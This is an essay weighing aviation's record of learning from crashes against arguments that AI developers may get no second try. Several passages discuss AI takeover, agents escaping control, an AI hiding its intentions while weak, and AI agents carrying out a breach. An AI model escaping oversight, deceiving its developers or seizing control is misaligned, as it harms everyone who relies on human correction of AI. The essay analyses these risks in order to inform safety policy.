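Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made two arguments for expecting institutions to fail on AI. One is that known problems often persist because nobody who could fix them would gain by doing so. The other is that institutions learn from their failures, and the first serious failure of a very capable AI might kill everyone. Aviation is a good counterexample to a sweeping version of the first argument. It is weak evidence against the second, because no plane crash could have ended aviation or killed everyone.

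### Why known problems persist

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, gives three main reasons why a society may leave a problem unsolved. The people who make the decision may not be the ones who would benefit. The people who know about the problem may have no way to convince those who could solve it. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad equilibrium, where all would gain by changing together but anyone who changes alone loses out. A better classified-ads site than Craigslist would struggle for this last reason, because neither buyers nor sellers will switch until the other group does.

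His main example is American babies who had to be fed through a vein. For decades the fat in their formula came from soybean oil, and many of them suffered liver damage. In one trial, 18 of the 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 on fish oil. In 2012 only one US hospital could provide the better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Nobody wanted the babies to die, but few people knew about the problem, and researchers had little to gain personally from running the large study that might have settled the matter.

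Yudkowsky sees a similar problem in AI. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect ruin, which MIRI reissued in revised form in 2025, he argues that developers' immediate incentives are to get today's systems working, and that these don't force anyone to solve the harder problems of systems smarter than people.

### How aviation got unstuck

Before 1976, American aviation had all three of these problems. FAA officials put up with an ambiguous phrase in approach clearances, but the people aboard TWA flight 514 bore the risk. United had no established way to pass its crew's warning to TWA. And a pilot who admitted a mistake when others kept quiet risked a suspended licence for little benefit.

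Each group had a selfish reason to take part in aviation's safety reporting. Pilots wanted to keep their licences, so the FAA offered to waive penalties for those who reported. The FAA wanted information that it couldn't get by threatening people, so it let NASA collect the reports. Unions wanted to protect their members, and they got seats on the committees that reviewed reports to airlines. The airlines later agreed to pool their safety data, so no airline had to expose its problems alone. These groups built a system for sharing safety problems despite having fought each other for decades over pay, blame and regulation.

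Aviation's record shows that competitors will sometimes share embarrassing information. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* doesn't claim otherwise. It offers a way to guess where society will succeed as well as where it will fail, and his theory may explain aviation's success. Aviation's relevance to AI depends on whether AI developers have similar incentives.

### Do AI developers have the same incentives?

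Airlines gain little by keeping safety lessons to themselves, because they don't compete on safety and one airline's crash may frighten every airline's customers. Pilots have an even stronger reason to want hazards fixed, because their lives depend on it. After some crashes, Congress forced through changes that officials had resisted or delayed, such as mandatory collision-avoidance equipment.

AI developers share some of these incentives. A disaster at one company would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear plants. The breaches of 2026 have already led to several bills in Congress. But sharing the details of a failure can help competitors, and a lead in AI may be worth far more than anything an airline could gain by hiding a faulty chart. Most of the harm from an ordinary failure also falls on someone other than the developer, as it did on Hugging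 Face.

In the worst case, the executives would die along with everyone else, but this risk may not make them as careful as pilots. A pilot can prevent a crash by turning back, while a developer who stops may expect a competitor to carry on. Yudkowsky predicts in his list that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If developers believe this, each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped, which is the kind of bad equilibrium he describes in his book.

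Airlines and the FAA didn't have to get rivals to hold back when they set up incident reporting, because a pilot who reports a mistake doesn't have to stop flying. AI developers could likewise share reports of failures without agreeing to slow down, so aviation is a better precedent for sharing information about AI than for restraining competition. Many of aviation's incentives were also created by law, including the penalty waiver for pilots who file reports, and a government could create similar incentives for AI companies.

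### The "no second try" objection

Even a company that shares everything needs to survive its failures to learn from them. Yudkowsky argues that once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, developers must get its goals right on the "first critical try", because "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He expects that people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

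Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, one of the book's online supplements, they make the comparison with aviation themselves. They write that investigators study every plane crash in great detail, whereas an AI company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They credit the FAA with the investigations, which are the NTSB's job.

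The contrast Yudkowsky and Soares drew in August 2025 was fairer then than it is now. OpenAI and outside researchers have since reconstructed the Hugging Face breach in some detail. But they still can't fully explain why training produced agents that would carry out such a breach, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider that kind of understanding essential.

### A simple model of learning from failure

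Suppose people need n serious failures to learn how to run advanced AI safely, and each failure has a chance q of being unrecoverable, meaning that it kills everyone or permanently ends human control. The chance of recovering from one failure is 1 − q, so the chance of recovering from all n is (1 − q)^n.

If it takes 20 failures and q is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through is about 82 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the chance is only 12 per cent. The chance also falls as the number of failures rises. Airlines have had far more than 200 fatal crashes to learn from. If AI needed 200 serious failures and q was 1 per cent, the chance of getting through would be 13 per cent.

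In aviation, q was zero, because even when a crash killed everyone on board, the rest of the industry survived to learn from it. When q is zero, the chance of getting through is 100 per cent, no matter how many failures it takes. Aviation's success is therefore evidence that institutions can learn from failures they survive, but it doesn't show how likely they are to survive failures of advanced AI.

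Learning from near misses can greatly improve the odds. Suppose that out of every ten dangerous events, one is a serious failure and nine are near misses. If q is 10 per cent, the chance that any one event is unrecoverable is only 1 per cent. Developers who learned as much from near misses as from serious failures would need only 20 events of either kind, and their chance of avoiding an unrecoverable one would rise from 12 to 82 per cent. The table also shows what happens if developers learn from only some near misses.

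| Share of near misses that teach a lesson | Chance of getting through if q is 1% | Chance of getting through if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 12% |
| One in ten | 90% | 34% |
| Half | 96% | 69% |
| All | 98% | 82% |

If half the near misses teach a lesson and q is 10 per cent, each event has a 54 per cent chance of teaching a lesson that people survive to use (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) and a 1 per cent chance of ending everything. The chance that the next lesson comes before the catastrophe is therefore 54/55, and the chance that 20 lessons come before it is (54/55)²⁰, or 69 per cent.

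Learning from just one near miss in ten nearly triples the chance of getting through when q is 10 per cent. But even that may be hard, because airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious but not after other near misses, and AI failures can look like good work.

One of the model's unrealistic assumptions is that q is constant, although a weak AI can't kill everyone and a much stronger one might. If 15 of the 20 lessons came from systems too weak to do lasting damage, and the last five failures each had a q of 10 per cent, the chance of surviving all 20 failures would be 59 per cent. If q were 30 per cent for those five, it would be 17 per cent. It therefore helps to learn as much as possible while AI is too weak to do lasting damage.

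Early lessons may also stop applying when developers replace their AI systems, which would increase n. This was less of a problem for airliners because, as Downer argues, their designs changed slowly. The model also treats failures as independent, although copies of one AI might all fail together. It assumes that the danger ends after the last lesson, but 67 people died over the Potomac in 2025, after almost a century of crash investigations. It also assumes that development continues after every failure. If an early disaster persuaded governments to halt it, the later failures might never happen.

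Nobody knows the values of q or n, so the model can't predict whether humanity will survive. But it helps clarify the disagreement, much of which is about how many of the lessons people can learn while q is still close to zero.

### How much can early failures teach?

Lawfare considers the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says he thinks this period could be very useful because developers can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that attempts a takeover. He adds that engineers sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by first practising in similar but safer conditions. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone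 Dies"* likewise objects that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentions all the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

Carlsmith also thinks people might avoid some critical tries. They could try to keep every AI too weak relative to the rest of the world to take over alone. It would be harder to ensure that no group of AIs could take over together, because people may need some AIs to guard against others. Many AIs might also seize power without coordinating. If one agent escaped in one country and another escaped six months later somewhere else, people might have time to contain the first and recover before the second.

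Aviation-style investigation would probably help most in that last case, because its purpose is to prevent a repeat accident. But six months is fast by aviation's standards. Seventeen months was not enough time for the authorities to act on the near miss that preceded the Überlingen collision.

Yudkowsky responds to arguments like Carlsmith's in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). He accepts that developers get many small tries, but says the project still gets only one. His main example is NASA's Mars Observer. Its engineers had flown earlier probes, could test this one on the ground and understood the physics very well, yet they lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up during eleven months in space, conditions that no test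 on Earth would have reproduced exactly.

He expects the gap between tests and reality to be much wider for AI. An AI that reasons well will know whether it is strong enough to defeat its developers, so its behaviour while weak may reveal little about what it would do once it is strong enough. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion.

The means of correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

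One reader replied that this is a disagreement about how much learning carries over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, and that Yudkowsky's examples can't settle it. That seems right. Careful engineers can fail on a first try, as they did with Mars Observer, or succeed, as they did with the Moon landing. Developers could gather some evidence by checking whether fixes for one model still work in the next, more capable one. But they could not safely test the step that worries Yudkowsky most, from an AI that can't take over to one that can.

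### Warnings that people ignore

A near miss helps only if somebody recognises it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible had sensors to detect hull damage. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in hull strain. Nobody at the company understood that this was an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

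They argue that AI developers are in OceanGate's position, because they can measure a model's behaviour but have no theory of which measurements indicate danger. Aviation's investigators have sometimes worked without being certain of a cause. The FAA ordered a redesign of the 737's rudder although nobody had proved that the valve jammed. But engineers understood the valve far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so they could be fairly confident the new design would work.

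People may also disagree about whether they have had a warning. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An event that alarms one person may look to another like a minor, easily fixed bug. The blogger titotal is more hopeful, and speculates in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that faulty AIs could guarantee warning shots, since a badly flawed system might attack before it was able to win.

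Even a disaster that everyone notices may change little. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Covid-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists couldn't rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also finds it quite plausible that no warning about superintelligence will produce an adequate response.

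Aviation's record is better, especially when somebody had a remedy ready. The FAA could order ground proximity warning systems within weeks of the TWA 514 crash because the technology already existed, but collision avoidance took decades because engineers still had to invent it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think governments will use a future shock well only if people prepare beforehand. They want governments to be ready to halt the race to superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to smaller steps, such as agreeing in advance who would investigate a serious AI failure and what records the company must keep.

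### Fifty years or three?

The US government began investigating air crashes in 1926, but NASA did not open the Aviation Safety Reporting System until 1976. At the pace of the past half-century, the risk to passengers falls by only about a fifth every three years, and the National Transportation Safety Board often takes more than three years to close a single recommendation.

Some experts think institutions may have no more than three years to learn how to manage AI. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover"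 to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and people would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military.

He gave more figures in an interview, speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks the risk of a takeover in the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they do not slow down. These figures fit together reasonably well, since a 50 per cent risk over three years is equivalent to about 21 per cent a year. But they are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers the way Arnold Barnett can count crashes.

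Christiano's warning deserves particular attention because he is relatively optimistic about learning from failure. In an earlier reply to Yudkowsky, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, he argued that researchers could learn a lot from experiments and trial and error about how to make AI safe. His concern now is largely about time. He doubts that governance is mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

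Christiano also thinks it may be dangerous to wait before slowing down. An aircraft is safe once regulators ground it, but if a company built a superintelligence and then paused, someone might steal it or the methods for building another. He therefore wants companies to halt work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

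In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect society to change more slowly. They agree that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want such institutions to change too, and suggest looking for ways to make drug testing faster.

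They disagree with Christiano partly about what AI can do. Many forecasts of a sudden leap assume that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and the results could change quickly.

They also say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's failures and misuse. In the simple model, resilience would reduce q. If a hospital can treat patients while its network is down, an AI failure that would otherwise have killed people might cause only financial losses. Aviation has also built resilience by training crews to cope with emergencies such as the one on United flight 232. Resilience is worth having whether Christiano or Kapoor and colleagues are right about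 timing, but it would offer little protection against an AI that nobody could stop.

A safety board for AI could take less than fifty years to develop, because its designers can copy existing institutions. ASRS opened sixteen months after the crash of TWA 514, and nuclear plant owners founded their own safety institute within a year of Three Mile Island. Training good investigators and earning people's trust takes longer. If Congress created an AI board in 2027 and the board's investigations took as long as the NTSB's often do, it might finish only one or two rounds of investigations before Christiano's three years were up.
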